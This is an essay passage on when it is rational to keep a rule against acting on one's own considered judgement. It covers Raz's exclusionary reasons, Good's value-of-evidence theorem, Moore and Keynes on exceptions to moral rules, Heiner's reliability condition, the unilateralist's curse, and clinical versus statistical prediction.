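# Rules against acting on your own best-supported conclusions

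## What such a rule does, and why an ideal reasoner would not need one

A person can reach the conclusion the evidence best supports and still have a rule against acting on that conclusion. Such rules are common in ordinary life. Some people never answer an angry letter on the day it arrives. Others won't drive after drinking, even if the trip is short and they feel sober. These rules sometimes forbid the right action, and the people who keep them usually know it. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied when such rules are still worth having, and whether it can be rational to keep obeying one when breaking it looks better.

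Joseph Raz gives a much-discussed example in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999, first published in 1975). Late one evening a friend offers Ann a complicated investment, and she has to answer that night. With a clear head she could work out whether to take it, but she has had a long day and doesn't trust her judgement. She has a rule against deciding such things when she is tired, so she turns the offer down. She refuses because she is in no state to form a view worth acting on. As Piller stresses in *Kinds of Practical Reasons* (2006), she does not refuse because the offer is bad; she has no view about whether it is.

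In a variant of the case, Ann does form a view. She knows someone with similar finances and about the same level of caution who took the same offer. She reads the papers through, and by eleven o'clock she thinks the investment is probably a good one, which is what her evidence supports. Her rule still forbids her to accept. In Raz's original version the rule only stops Ann from guessing, but here it stops her from doing what she has good grounds to think is best, and it is much less obvious why anyone would want such a rule.

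Two standards of rationality apply to Ann at eleven o'clock. Epistemic rationality is believing what one's evidence supports, to the degree it supports it. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that the investment will pay off, Ann is epistemically rational when she is 60% confident that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Ann's rule governs how she acts on her confidence, so she can follow it and still be 60% confident. Whether it is a good rule is therefore an instrumental question, which depends on whether a person with Ann's goals does better over the years by having it.

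"Better" has to mean better in fact, which can differ from what looks better at the time. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that, unknown to them, contains petrol. Pouring from it fits what the person wants and believes, but on some theories of what people have reason to do, there is no reason to pour. The same distinction applies to exceptions to a rule. A case is an apparent exception if breaking the rule looks best to the person deciding, and a genuine exception if breaking the rule really would be best. Ann knows that she is facing an apparent exception, but not whether it is also a genuine one.

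How much Ann's rule can help her depends on how she holds it. She might hold it as a rule of thumb, a general guide that gives way whenever the case seems to call for something else. She might then remember at nine o'clock that late decisions tend to go badly, but set the rule aside at eleven when offered an investment that looks good. Or she might hold it as a standing rule, a general prescription that she adopts in advance and treats as settling what to do in every case it covers. A standing rule can have exceptions written into it. Ann's could allow her to decide about sums under fifty pounds even when she is tired. But it cannot contain an exception for whenever accepting seems wise, because she would have to use her tired judgement to find out whether the exception applied.

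The alternative to both is case-by-case judgement, which means doing what seems best in each case on one's present evidence. A rule of thumb is closer to this than it looks. It may save its holder from having to think, and it may give her one more piece of evidence to think about. But once she has thought, if her conclusion disagrees with the rule of thumb, she follows her conclusion, just as she would have without the rule. A standing rule can improve on her considered judgement only in cases where it stops her from following that judgement, and in those cases a rule of thumb has no effect.

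### Reasons not to act on reasons

In the ordinary picture of deciding, a person weighs the considerations for and against an act and acts on the heavier side. Raz calls this acting on the balance of reasons. Ann's tiredness does not fit easily into this picture. The fees and the risk are reasons against investing, but her tiredness is not, because it does not make the investment any worse.

The rule also does not weaken the case in favour of investing. Piller illustrates this by comparing Ann with two people who have made promises. The first has promised to join their friends in whatever they do, and finds that the friends are planning something dangerous. Safety can then outweigh the promise, which still counts for something, but for less. The second has promised a robber not to call the police. The circumstances cancel that promise, so it counts for nothing. Ann's reasons for investing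 are neither outweighed nor cancelled. The fact that a person so like her took the offer is as good a reason as it ever was, but she isn't going to act on it.

Ann's tiredness is what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Unlike high fees, which bear on the investment itself, her tiredness bears on whether she should let the merits of the investment decide the matter tonight. In Raz's analysis, a rule combines an ordinary reason to do what the rule prescribes with an exclusionary reason not to follow some of the considerations that compete with it. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, adds that, for Raz, an exclusionary reason prevails over a conflicting reason it covers because it belongs to a higher level, so nobody has to compare their weights.

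The exclusion may be narrow. Kiesewetter (2024), in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, discusses another of Raz's characters, Colin, who has promised his wife to decide about their son's education purely in the son's interests. If Colin sends the boy to a private school, he will have to stay in his job and give up the book he badly wants to write. Giving up the book would be a real loss to him, but he has promised not to act on that consideration. He may still weigh everything that bears on his son's interests in the usual way.

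An exclusionary reason also does not forbid thinking. Perry says explicitly that, for Raz, a person under authority may judge what would be best on the merits and is barred only from acting on that judgement. The same is true of a rule one has made for oneself, so Ann may still work out that the investment was a bargain.

Critics doubt that exclusion is a separate way for one reason to defeat another. Raz's evidence for it comes partly from a soldier, Jeremy, whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. Jeremy thinks there may be a good case for refusing, but he obeys because it is an order. If he had refused and been right on the merits, the officer would have felt torn between approving of what he did and blaming him for doing it. Raz takes this mixed feeling as a sign that people assess such acts at two levels. Piller answers that a choice between loyalty and justice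 leaves the same unease, and nobody supposes that those are on different levels. Piller also points to Raz's concession that Jeremy would refuse to commit an atrocity. He argues that Jeremy can only know whether an order is ordinary enough to exclude his doubts by comparing it with what is wrong with carrying it out, which means weighing reasons. Piller treats Ann's desire for her decision to come from careful thought as another reason to be weighed with the rest.

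Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, objects instead that deciding in advance to do something does not change the reasons for and against doing it. At most, it gives a person grounds to believe that the earlier decision is a better guide than a fresh one would be. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, goes further and argues that practical reasoning never needs exclusionary reasons.

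Piller seems right about the atrocity. Any sensible standing rule has limits, and somebody has to set them by comparing what the rule achieves with what is lost by following it. But Ann can make that comparison on a quiet Sunday, for late-night offers in general, and not repeat it at eleven o'clock with this offer in front of her. Raz's idea accurately describes what someone with a standing rule does: she leaves certain considerations out of the decision while granting that they are good ones. It is harder to say whether she is justified in leaving them out when she can see that they would have outweighed the others.

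### The benchmark

We can find out what Ann's rule could be for by asking who would have no use for it. Imagine a reasoner who always revises beliefs correctly in the light of new evidence, whose goals stay the same, and whom nobody rewards or punishes for how it decides. Thinking takes this reasoner no time or effort. It picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. As Thoma notes in *Advice for the Steady* (2017), most decision theorists regard their subject as the theory of instrumental rationality, and this is the orthodox version of it for choices under uncertainty. Thoma argues that the orthodox requirements bind only people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable. The ideal reasoner is still the right starting point, because the case against rules is clearest for it.

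Suppose someone offers this reasoner a bet that wins or loses 10, with a 0.6 chance of winning. Before deciding, the reasoner sees a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is right 80% of the time whether the bet will win or lose.

Over a hundred such offers, sixty bets would win and forty would lose. The signal is favourable for 48 of the winners and, wrongly, for 8 of the losers. Taking those 56 bets brings in 480 and loses 80, a gain of 400. The other 44 offers, where the signal is unfavourable, contain 12 winners and 32 losers, and taking them would lose 200. A policy is a plan, judged as a whole, that says what to do in each situation that may arise. Only four policies are possible here:

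| Policy | If the signal is favourable | If the signal is unfavourable | Average value per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | Bet | Bet | 2 |
| Follow the signal | Bet | Decline | 4 |
| Defy the signal | Decline | Bet | −2 |
| Never bet | Decline | Decline | 0 |

So the best plan to make in advance is to follow the signal, which is worth twice as much as always betting. A reasoner with no plan, who does whatever looks best on the day, will make exactly the same choices. After a favourable signal the chance of winning is 48 in 56, or about 86%, so it bets. After an unfavourable one the chance is 12 in 44, or about 27%, so it declines. A standing rule of always betting would reduce its expected gain by 2 per offer, while a rule of betting only on favourable signals would change nothing.

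This is an instance of a general result that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, in a three-page note called "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which is short enough to give here. Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis h, u(a, h) for the value of doing act a if h is true, and e for the possible results of some observation. A person who chooses without making the observation can expect

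maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h)

which is the expected value of whichever single act looks best now. A person who makes the observation first, and then picks the act that looks best in the light of the result, can expect

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h).

Good's theorem is that the second quantity is never smaller than the first, provided that the observation is free. The probability of a result, times the probability of a hypothesis given that result, is the probability of the two together. With that substitution the two expressions become

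maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h) for choosing now, and

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h) for looking first.

They differ only in where the maximum is taken. Someone who chooses now has to pick one act to cover every result, while someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result. The person who looks could still pick the same act every time, so looking cannot leave them worse off on average. In the bet, choosing now is worth the larger of 4 − 2 and 0, which is 2. Looking first is worth the larger of 4 and 0, plus the larger of −2 and 0, which is 4.

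The two values are equal only if the same act is best whatever the observation shows. For example, if the signal were right just 55% of the time, the chance of winning after an unfavourable reading would still be about 55%. The reasoner would bet either way, so the signal would neither help nor harm it.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked a decade earlier why, if a probability calculated from a little evidence is correct relative to that evidence, anyone should prefer one calculated from more. Torsell's history includes earlier versions of Good's answer in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and a 1954 proof by the statistician L. J. Savage. Ayer had asked about evidence a person already has, whereas the theorem seems to be about gathering more. Good replied that consulting what one already knows is itself an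 observation, and usually takes almost no effort. So the theorem also covers a person who knows something relevant and declines to use it, which is what Ann's rule requires of her.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that the expected utility of a whole plan splits into separate parts, one for each thing the person might learn, each weighted by its probability. What the plan prescribes after one signal doesn't affect how well it does after another. A plan that is best as a whole must therefore be best in every part that has some chance of coming up. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, they will still want to follow the plan when they reach any of those parts. Economists call this dynamic consistency. For such a person, sticking to the best plan and doing whatever looks best when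 the time comes lead to the same acts, so the best plan to make in advance is to act on whatever one later believes.

Even an ideal reasoner that gets tired would not need such a rule. Suppose its late-night impressions are right only 55% of the time, and it knows this. It will give a late-night impression only the weight that a 55% signal deserves, find that this isn't enough to change its mind, and act as it would have without the impression. Correct updating already includes any discount that a rule against late decisions could impose. A rule can only remove options, and a reasoner that always picks the best available option, given what it knows, gains nothing from having fewer.

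### Where the assumptions fail

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz says that the theorem's conclusion is false without restrictions. The proof depends on assumptions, and people violate most of them every day. A rule might be useful wherever one of them is violated, as small changes to the same bet show.

The most familiar failure is an error that the person does not correct for. Suppose the signal is the bettor's own late-night hunch. It is right 55% of the time, but the bettor follows it in the belief that it is right 80% of the time. Over a hundred offers, the bettor accepts 33 of the sixty winners and 18 of the forty losers, earning 150, or 1.5 per offer. A rule of always betting, whatever the hunch, earns 2 per offer. The bet is the same one the ideal reasoner faced, so the shortfall comes entirely from the bettor's overconfidence in the hunch. Whether a rule does better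 depends on how common and how serious such mistakes are. Perry mentions, on Raz's behalf, the possibility that fixing a course of action in advance reduces overall error when a person must act with impaired rationality.

In other cases the belief is sound but something else changes. A bettor might see an unfavourable signal, understand that the chance of winning is down to 27%, and bet anyway because being at the table has made them want the thrill. If they do this every time, they average 2 per offer, measured by the goals they had that morning, when they could have averaged 4. The rule "bet only on a favourable signal" can help this bettor, although it made no difference to the ideal reasoner. Judgement can change as well as desire. Moore's model of someone with good reason to keep to an earlier decision is Ulysses, who knew that he would decide worse within earshot of the Sirens than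 he had before.

Other people may also respond to the way a person decides. Suppose the person offering the bet will accept an average loss of 2 but not 4, and can tell in advance which bettors will use the signal. Those who will use it get no offers and earn nothing, while those known to bet regardless get every offer and earn an average of 2 each time. A bettor with accurate beliefs and steady desires can therefore do better with a rule that forbids using good evidence. Good's theorem does not apply, because it compares choosing with and without an observation when the same bet is available either way, and here anyone disposed to look is not offered the bet.

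A more technical assumption is that the person values uncertain prospects by their expected utility. Many people don't. For instance, they will pay to avoid odds they cannot estimate. Jaffray shows that people with such attitudes may stop wanting to follow the plan they first judged best, and may even pay not to receive information. Some philosophers use this result to explain how it can make sense to continue a long project after bad news.

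These failures challenge the idea of a rational person obeying a rule to different degrees. The bettor who overrates a hunch has a mistaken belief, so a critic can fairly say that the solution is to correct it. But more accurate beliefs would not help the customer whose offers depend on not using the signal.

### The cost of deliberating

The remaining assumption is that gathering evidence and thinking take no time or effort. The least disputed reason for having rules is that both do. Someone can accept Good's theorem in full, and suppose that people make no mistakes in reasoning, and still agree with this.

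In the original bet, with its 80% signal, looking raises the average value of an offer from 2 to 4. If reading the signal properly takes an hour of work that the bettor would pay 3 to avoid, looking first is worth 4 − 3, or 1, while betting without looking is worth 2. Over a hundred offers, the careful bettor ends up with 100 and the one who follows a simple rule ends up with 200. The careful bettor made the better choice on the 44 occasions when the signal was unfavourable, but the work of reading all hundred signals outweighed the gain. Perry gives this as one of Raz's grounds for rules. If a type of situation is going to recur, the time and effort saved by not reassessing the reasons each time can justify settling the matter in advance. Moore, though hostile to exclusionary reasons in that paper, agrees that it is sensible to leave an earlier decision alone when deciding again would take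 more effort than any improvement in the decision could justify.

We can also infer from the argument roughly what the rule should look like. If the stake were 100 instead of 10, the signal would be worth 20 per offer, well above the 3 that an hour's work costs. A sensible bettor would therefore follow a rule for small bets and think about large ones. They need to divide the two by something they can see at a glance, like the size of the stake. A rule of betting "unless a careful look at the signal would change my mind" saves no work, because applying it requires taking that careful look. It also helps to draw the line once, ahead of time. Estimating whether a question deserves an hour's thought also takes some thought, and a person who did it afresh for every trivial choice would lose much of the time the rule had saved.

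But the saving comes from not looking. Suppose the bettor has looked, and the signal was unfavourable. Any time spent deliberating is already gone, so it has no bearing on the choice. Betting now would lose about 4.5 on average, and declining loses nothing. The time deliberation takes can justify a rule against opening a question, but not a rule for ignoring an answer already in hand. Ann already has her answer at eleven o'clock, when she has read the papers and made up her mind. If her rule is right to hold her back even then, the most likely reason is that conclusions she reaches in that state are wrong more often than they seem to her to be.

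## When apparent exceptions are mostly mistakes

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that almost anyone who considers breaking a useful moral rule is in Ann's position, whether or not they are tired. (He is not the Moore who criticised exclusionary reasons.) He argues this in section 99 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), in the fifth chapter, *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*. Moore believed that the right act is the one that produces the most good, and that no kind of act, not even breaking a promise, can be shown to turn out worse than its alternative every time. Rules therefore have real exceptions, and someone who never breaks a rule will sometimes do the wrong thing. Moore still concluded that people should always keep a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised.

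Moore's argument starts from how rare the exceptions are. If keeping a promise does more good than breaking it in the large majority of cases, then any particular promise is very probably one to keep. A person's only grounds for breaking it are their own view that the present case is different. That view depends on guesses about what each choice would lead to and how good or bad the results would be. Moore doubted that such guesses are ever reliable enough to outweigh the general probability. They are also seldom impartial, because people tend to ask whether they may break a rule when they want something that breaking it would get them. He was sure that genuine exceptions exist, but thought that "we can never know which those cases are".

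The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had already argued that people do more good over time by following rules than by judging each act separately. Moore was stricter than either, since he wanted people to keep the rule even when the evidence for breaking it looked compelling.

Moore also argued against breaking a rule when someone can see clearly that the exception is justified. Other people will notice what the act has in common with ordinary wrongdoing and overlook the special circumstances that justified it. So if the example has any influence, it will mostly encourage harmful breaches. It will also affect the person who set it, because someone who has approved of breaking a promise once will find it easier to approve again with less excuse. Moore thought it right to punish a person who had broken a good rule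 for a good reason, since letting them off would encourage others who had no such reason.

Moore did not extend this advice to every rule. A rule might be useful if everyone followed it, though hardly anyone does. In a society where some kinds of theft are normal, he thought it very doubtful that one person does any good by abstaining from them. And where a custom is clearly worse than some alternative, breaking it does good by setting an example.

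### Keynes's reply

John Maynard Keynes, the future economist, read *Principia Ethica* as an undergraduate in 1903 and thought it a masterpiece, apart from its advice about rules. Within months he had written a paper attacking the chapter containing that advice. According to Marouzi's *In Search of Lost Reason* (2024), he read a memoir, *My Early Beliefs*, to close Bloomsbury friends in 1938. In it he recalled that he and his fellow students had insisted on judging "every individual case on its merits". They had also thought themselves wise, experienced and disciplined enough to do it well.

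Keynes thought the weak point in Moore's argument was its theory of probability. *Keynes and the Ethics of Socialism* (2019), an article critical of both his politics and his philosophy, reconstructs the objection. Keynes took Moore to be relying on the frequency theory, which defines a probability as how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. A particular act in its circumstances belongs to no such series. So on that theory nobody can say what the act's effects will probably be, and the general rule is the only guide left. Keynes spent years developing an alternative, published in 1921 as *A Treatise on Probability*, which treats probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. On this view, a person can often grasp that relation directly in a single case, so someone who sees that breaking a promise would probably do more good than keeping it could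 reasonably break it.

Keynes was right that people can act sensibly without knowing that they face a genuine exception, as long as an exception is likely enough. But a better theory of probability does not make anyone better at estimating probabilities. Someone who decides case by case whether to keep a promise will still sometimes be wrong, and Moore's argument depends on how often.

By 1938 Keynes thought that he and his friends had held a "disastrously mistaken" view of human nature. They had assumed that people were already rational and decent enough to do without fixed rules of conduct. *The Ethics of Keynes* (Mitchell, 2017) quotes his recollection that they had rejected every version of original sin, including the idea that most men have irrational springs of wickedness in them. They had not realised that civilisation was a "thin and precarious crust" that only rules and conventions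 kept in place. *A Treatise on Probability and "My Early Beliefs"* (Hirai, 2002) links the loss of his early faith in human rationality to the chaos in Europe after the First World War.

Keynes came to accept much of what Moore said about human fallibility, but he still rejected Moore's conclusion. He called himself an immoralist, meaning someone who recognises no duty to obey general rules, and added that it was too late for him to change. He also admitted that he still credited other people, and doubtless himself, with more rationality than they had. His position may have been stubborn, but it is consistent, because people can be poor judges of exceptions and still do better by making some, depending on how often they are wrong and how much harm their mistakes do.

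### How reliable does an exception have to be?

The economist Ronald Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), found a way to make this exact. Heiner wanted to know when people are better off without some action in their repertoire, given that they will sometimes use it at the wrong time. Breaking a promise is an action of this kind. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the algebra, which needs five quantities. Applied to exceptions, they are:

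- π, the share of cases that are genuine exceptions
- r, the chance that the person breaks the rule when the exception is genuine
- w, the chance that the person breaks the rule when it is not
- g, the gain from breaking the rule rightly
- l, the loss from breaking it wrongly

In an average case, a person who allows exceptions gains πrg from the genuine ones and loses (1 − π)wl through mistakes. Allowing exceptions is worthwhile only if the gain is larger than the loss. Rearranged, this gives Heiner's reliability condition:

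r/w > (l/g) × (1 − π)/π

The left side is a ratio that measures how well the person tells genuine exceptions from false ones. The right side is the lowest ratio at which making exceptions is worthwhile. This threshold rises when mistakes do more harm relative to the benefit of successes, and when genuine exceptions are rarer.

Suppose someone makes a thousand promises, and 20 of them really would be better broken, so π is 0.02. This person judges well. They spot 18 of the 20, so r is 0.9, and they wrongly break only 49 of the 980 promises they ought to keep, so w is 0.05. Breaking a promise rightly gains 10 and breaking one wrongly loses 10. Allowing exceptions therefore gains 180 and loses 490, which is 310 worse than keeping every promise, or 0.31 per promise. This agrees with the condition, because r/w is 18 and would have to be more than 49 for exceptions to be worth allowing.

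This person is right about 95% of the promises they should keep and 90% of those they should break. But when they conclude that they ought to break a promise, they are usually wrong. Of the 67 times they reach that conclusion, only 18, or about 27%, are genuine exceptions. Genuine exceptions are so rare that a small error rate among the 980 ordinary promises produces more false exceptions than there are real ones. The person's judgement is still useful, since it picks out a group of promises in which 27% are genuine exceptions, compared with 2% of all promises. But if wrongly breaking a promise is as bad as wrongly keeping one, that share would have to be above 50% for breaking the promise to be justified.

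Moore had this situation in mind, and he is right about it. Now suppose all the promises are to meet friends for lunch. Missing lunch for a bad reason annoys a friend and loses 1, while missing it for a good one, such as taking an injured cyclist to hospital, still gains 10. The person's judgement is as good as before, and 73% of their apparent exceptions are still mistakes. But the threshold has fallen from 49 to 4.9, well below the 18 real exceptions. Allowing exceptions gains 180 and loses 49, so someone who never misses a lunch does worse by 131 over a thousand promises.

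Moore's "never" therefore holds only for some values of these quantities. His main argument compares the rule's chance of being right with the person's, but leaves out how bad each kind of mistake is. Heiner's condition is equivalent to requiring that the chance of an apparent exception being genuine exceed l/(g + l). If a wrongful breach loses ten times what a rightful one gains, that chance must exceed about 91%. If it loses a tenth as much, about 9% is enough. This may be part of why people treat a rule against killing so much more strictly than a rule against being late.

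Moore's other points also fit into the formula, and some strengthen his case. Wanting the result makes a person see exceptions that are not there, which raises w. If w doubles to 0.1, the ratio falls from 18 to 9. Setting a bad example reduces the gain from rightful breaches and adds to the loss from wrongful ones. Suppose each missed lunch does 2 units of harm by making people more casual about promises. The 18 rightful absences then gain 8 each, or 144 in all, while the 49 wrongful ones lose 3 each, or 147, so "never miss a lunch" narrowly becomes the better rule.

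There are also options between "never" and "whenever it seems best", because Heiner's condition can give different answers for different kinds of case. Among promises that someone could keep only by ignoring a medical emergency, perhaps 90% would be better broken. With equal stakes, the threshold for that group is about 0.11, so even a person who could not tell good exceptions from bad ones at all, and whose ratio was therefore 1, would do well to break these promises. The rule should therefore be to keep promises except in medical emergencies. Like Ann's exception for small sums, this one works because people can apply it without relying on the judgement that produced 49 false exceptions.

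The condition also affects what a rule should tell people to do. Langlois considers someone who has to match their action to one of three changing situations. A match is worth 3 and a mismatch is worth nothing, but a general-purpose action is always worth 2. Trying to match is better only if the person gets it right more than two-thirds of the time. As the world becomes less predictable, they will eventually fall below that threshold and should then take the general-purpose action every time. They will look like someone with a fixed habit in an unchanging world, but they act this way because they cannot keep up with the changes. A rule for people who misread their circumstances should therefore prescribe something tolerable in all of them, even if it is seldom the best action in any. Ann's rule does this, because declining an offer is rarely a disaster.

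### When any one of several people can act

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits. He thought they could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate a problem that Moore did not discuss. If any one member of a group can act for all of them, whoever acts will tend to be the one who made the most optimistic mistake.

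In the model, several people are each considering the same project, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the project's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so they average zero and about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1.

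Suppose the true value is −1. A single judge goes ahead only if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five judges avoid that mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With twenty judges, the figure is 97%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The group is biased towards action because the highest estimate decides, even though no judge is selfish or makes estimates that lean towards action.

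A fair assessment must also count the good projects that go ahead. The table shows the same model for a project worth +1, and adds a majority vote.

| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) goes ahead | Ratio of good to harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16% | 84% | 5.3 |
| Any one of five | 58% | 99.99% | 1.7 |
| Majority of five | 3% | 97% | 31 |

The last column is Heiner's r/w for the group. Letting any of the five act alone almost guarantees that good projects happen, but it reduces the ratio from 5.3 to 1.7. If harmful projects are five times as common as good ones, and the stakes are equal, the threshold is 5. One judge deciding for everyone would narrowly exceed it, and a majority vote would exceed it too, but five judges who are each as good as that one would do more harm than good if they acted independently.

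The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If all five have to agree, a project worth +1 is blocked 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

A sufficiently careful judge could allow for all this without any rule. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's decision makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. If the others act on their own impressions, this means they all thought publishing was a bad idea. Suppose there are five scientists, each of whose impressions is right 75% of the time, and the paper is as likely to be good for the world as bad. With one favourable impression and four unfavourable ones, the chance that publishing is right is only 1 in 28. A scientist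 who likes the idea should therefore not publish, even before hearing what the others think.

But if everyone reasons this way, everyone will keep quiet whatever they think, and no one will learn anything from their silence. The stable solution is for each scientist who likes the idea to publish only some of the time, or about 15% of the time with fifteen scientists. Even then they make many more mistakes than they would by taking a vote. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could do such calculations or usually put numbers on the values involved.

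"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity. When several people are working for the common good and any of them could act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias toward acting. Sharing evidence may be enough if it brings them to agree. Otherwise they can follow a rule about who decides, such as deferring to existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can imagine how such a vote would go and act accordingly. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though it would leave everyone dependent on one person's judgement.

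Like Ann's rule, these leave people free to keep their opinions, and whether a dissenter should become less confident is a separate question. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

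### When the lone dissenter is right

The principle leads to the wrong choice whenever the person who wants to act is right and everyone else is wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people cleared to read them presumably thought they should stay secret. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among his colleagues and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the same argument, admits that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing.

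In the table, majority voting stops a good project only 3% of the time, but that figure depends on the judges making independent mistakes. If the majority all share the same prejudice, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion, and they will reliably outvote anyone who has seen past it. Cases like Galileo's seem to fit this pattern. The result also depends on who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Ellsberg might have won a ballot that included the public as well as the officials who could have leaked the papers. That seems reasonable in his case, although it gives people in his position a good deal of freedom to choose an electorate that agrees with them.

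Some critics think such rules would prevent too much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the desire to fit in already hold back most people who disagree with those around them, and that another reason to conform would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. In the 2013 version, they say that if this respect is still excessive, removing only the curse could make things worse. So although acting alone creates a bias towards action in the model, whether members of a particular group should do it less depends on their other biases.

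Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. Suppose a researcher uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Many competing researchers are doing the same, so whoever puts a molecule forward may well have overrated it. Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly put it forward anyway, because the later stages of drug development exist partly to catch dangerous side effects. In Heiner's terms, those later checks make l small. Where such checks are missing, l can be enormous. Armstrong's examples include future artificial intelligence, research that could let a dangerous flu virus escape, and lead in petrol in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to regulate pollution.

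### Why trust the person who makes the rule?

All these arguments assume that people are bad at recognising exceptions. But people also have to choose the rules, and if they cannot be trusted to judge one promise, it isn't obvious why they should be trusted to choose a policy for all promises. Alexander, in *The Gap* (1991), raises this problem for legal rules. He suggests that rule-makers may know more than the people who follow the rules, or may decide in better conditions.

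A drug regulator who has seen the results of thousands of trials knows things that a doctor with one desperate patient does not. Ann has no such advantage over herself, so her rule has to depend on the conditions in which she makes it. On a quiet Sunday she is rested, with no deadline and no particular offer to consider, so the bias that worried Moore, wanting what the exception would bring, has little effect. She can also look back over several years of late-night decisions and see how they turned out, whereas at eleven o'clock at night she is mostly thinking about the current one.

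She does not need to be very accurate, either. In the first promise example, r/w was 18 and the threshold was 49, so someone choosing a rule could overestimate their own ratio by a factor of two and a half and still correctly decide against exceptions. If the two numbers are close together, choosing wrongly matters little, because allowing exceptions gains or loses almost nothing on average. A large error is more serious in a rule than in a single decision, though, because the person repeats it every time the rule applies. Someone who puts the harm of wrongly missing a lunch at 10, when it is really 1, will adopt the strict rule and lose 0.13 on every promise for as long as they keep it.

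A good rule can also spread without anyone working it out from scratch or understanding why it works. Langlois notes that people who attempt too many things they cannot do reliably will tend to do worse than others, and may copy those who do better. This gives some support to Moore's preference for rules that people already practise. But Langlois adds that explanations based on selection need the usual caution, and a custom can also last because it suits the people with the power to enforce it.

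If the reason to follow a rule is that it was made in better conditions for judgement, the same reasoning can favour an exception. Suppose a friend fails to repay a man, and that night he angrily swears never to lend money again. If he calmly decides a year later that he should lend to his sister, he made that judgement in better conditions than the rule, and Alexander's argument favours following it.

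Good conditions for thinking are not enough to make judgements about exceptions reliable. Keynes and his friends had a general policy of judging every case on its merits. They had leisure, intelligence and plenty of criticism from one another, yet by Keynes's own later account they were disastrously wrong about human nature. They had no record of how often their judgements about exceptions turned out to be right.

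## What happens when people overrule a rule that usually does better

Courts and large employers keep records of thousands of similar decisions, including the score or rule that applied to each and often what happened afterwards. Researchers can therefore check whether the people who overruled the rule were right.

Research of this kind began in psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of forecasting how someone will behave. A clinician studies the person and forms an impression. A statistical rule uses how often people with the same recorded characteristics have behaved that way before. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses how narrow Meehl's question was. Meehl considered only predictions with a short list of possible answers, gave both sides the same data, and scored them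 on their average performance over many cases.

The earliest study Meehl found dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board. Burgess gave each prisoner a point for every favourable factor he had out of 21, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. One identified the men who would keep to their parole about as well as the score did, but was much worse at identifying those who would break it. The other matched the score on the violators and did worse on the rest. Both psychiatrists could call a case uncertain, while the score made a prediction for everyone.

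Later studies mostly had similar results. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 of them in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. On average, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. In about half, neither had a clear advantage.

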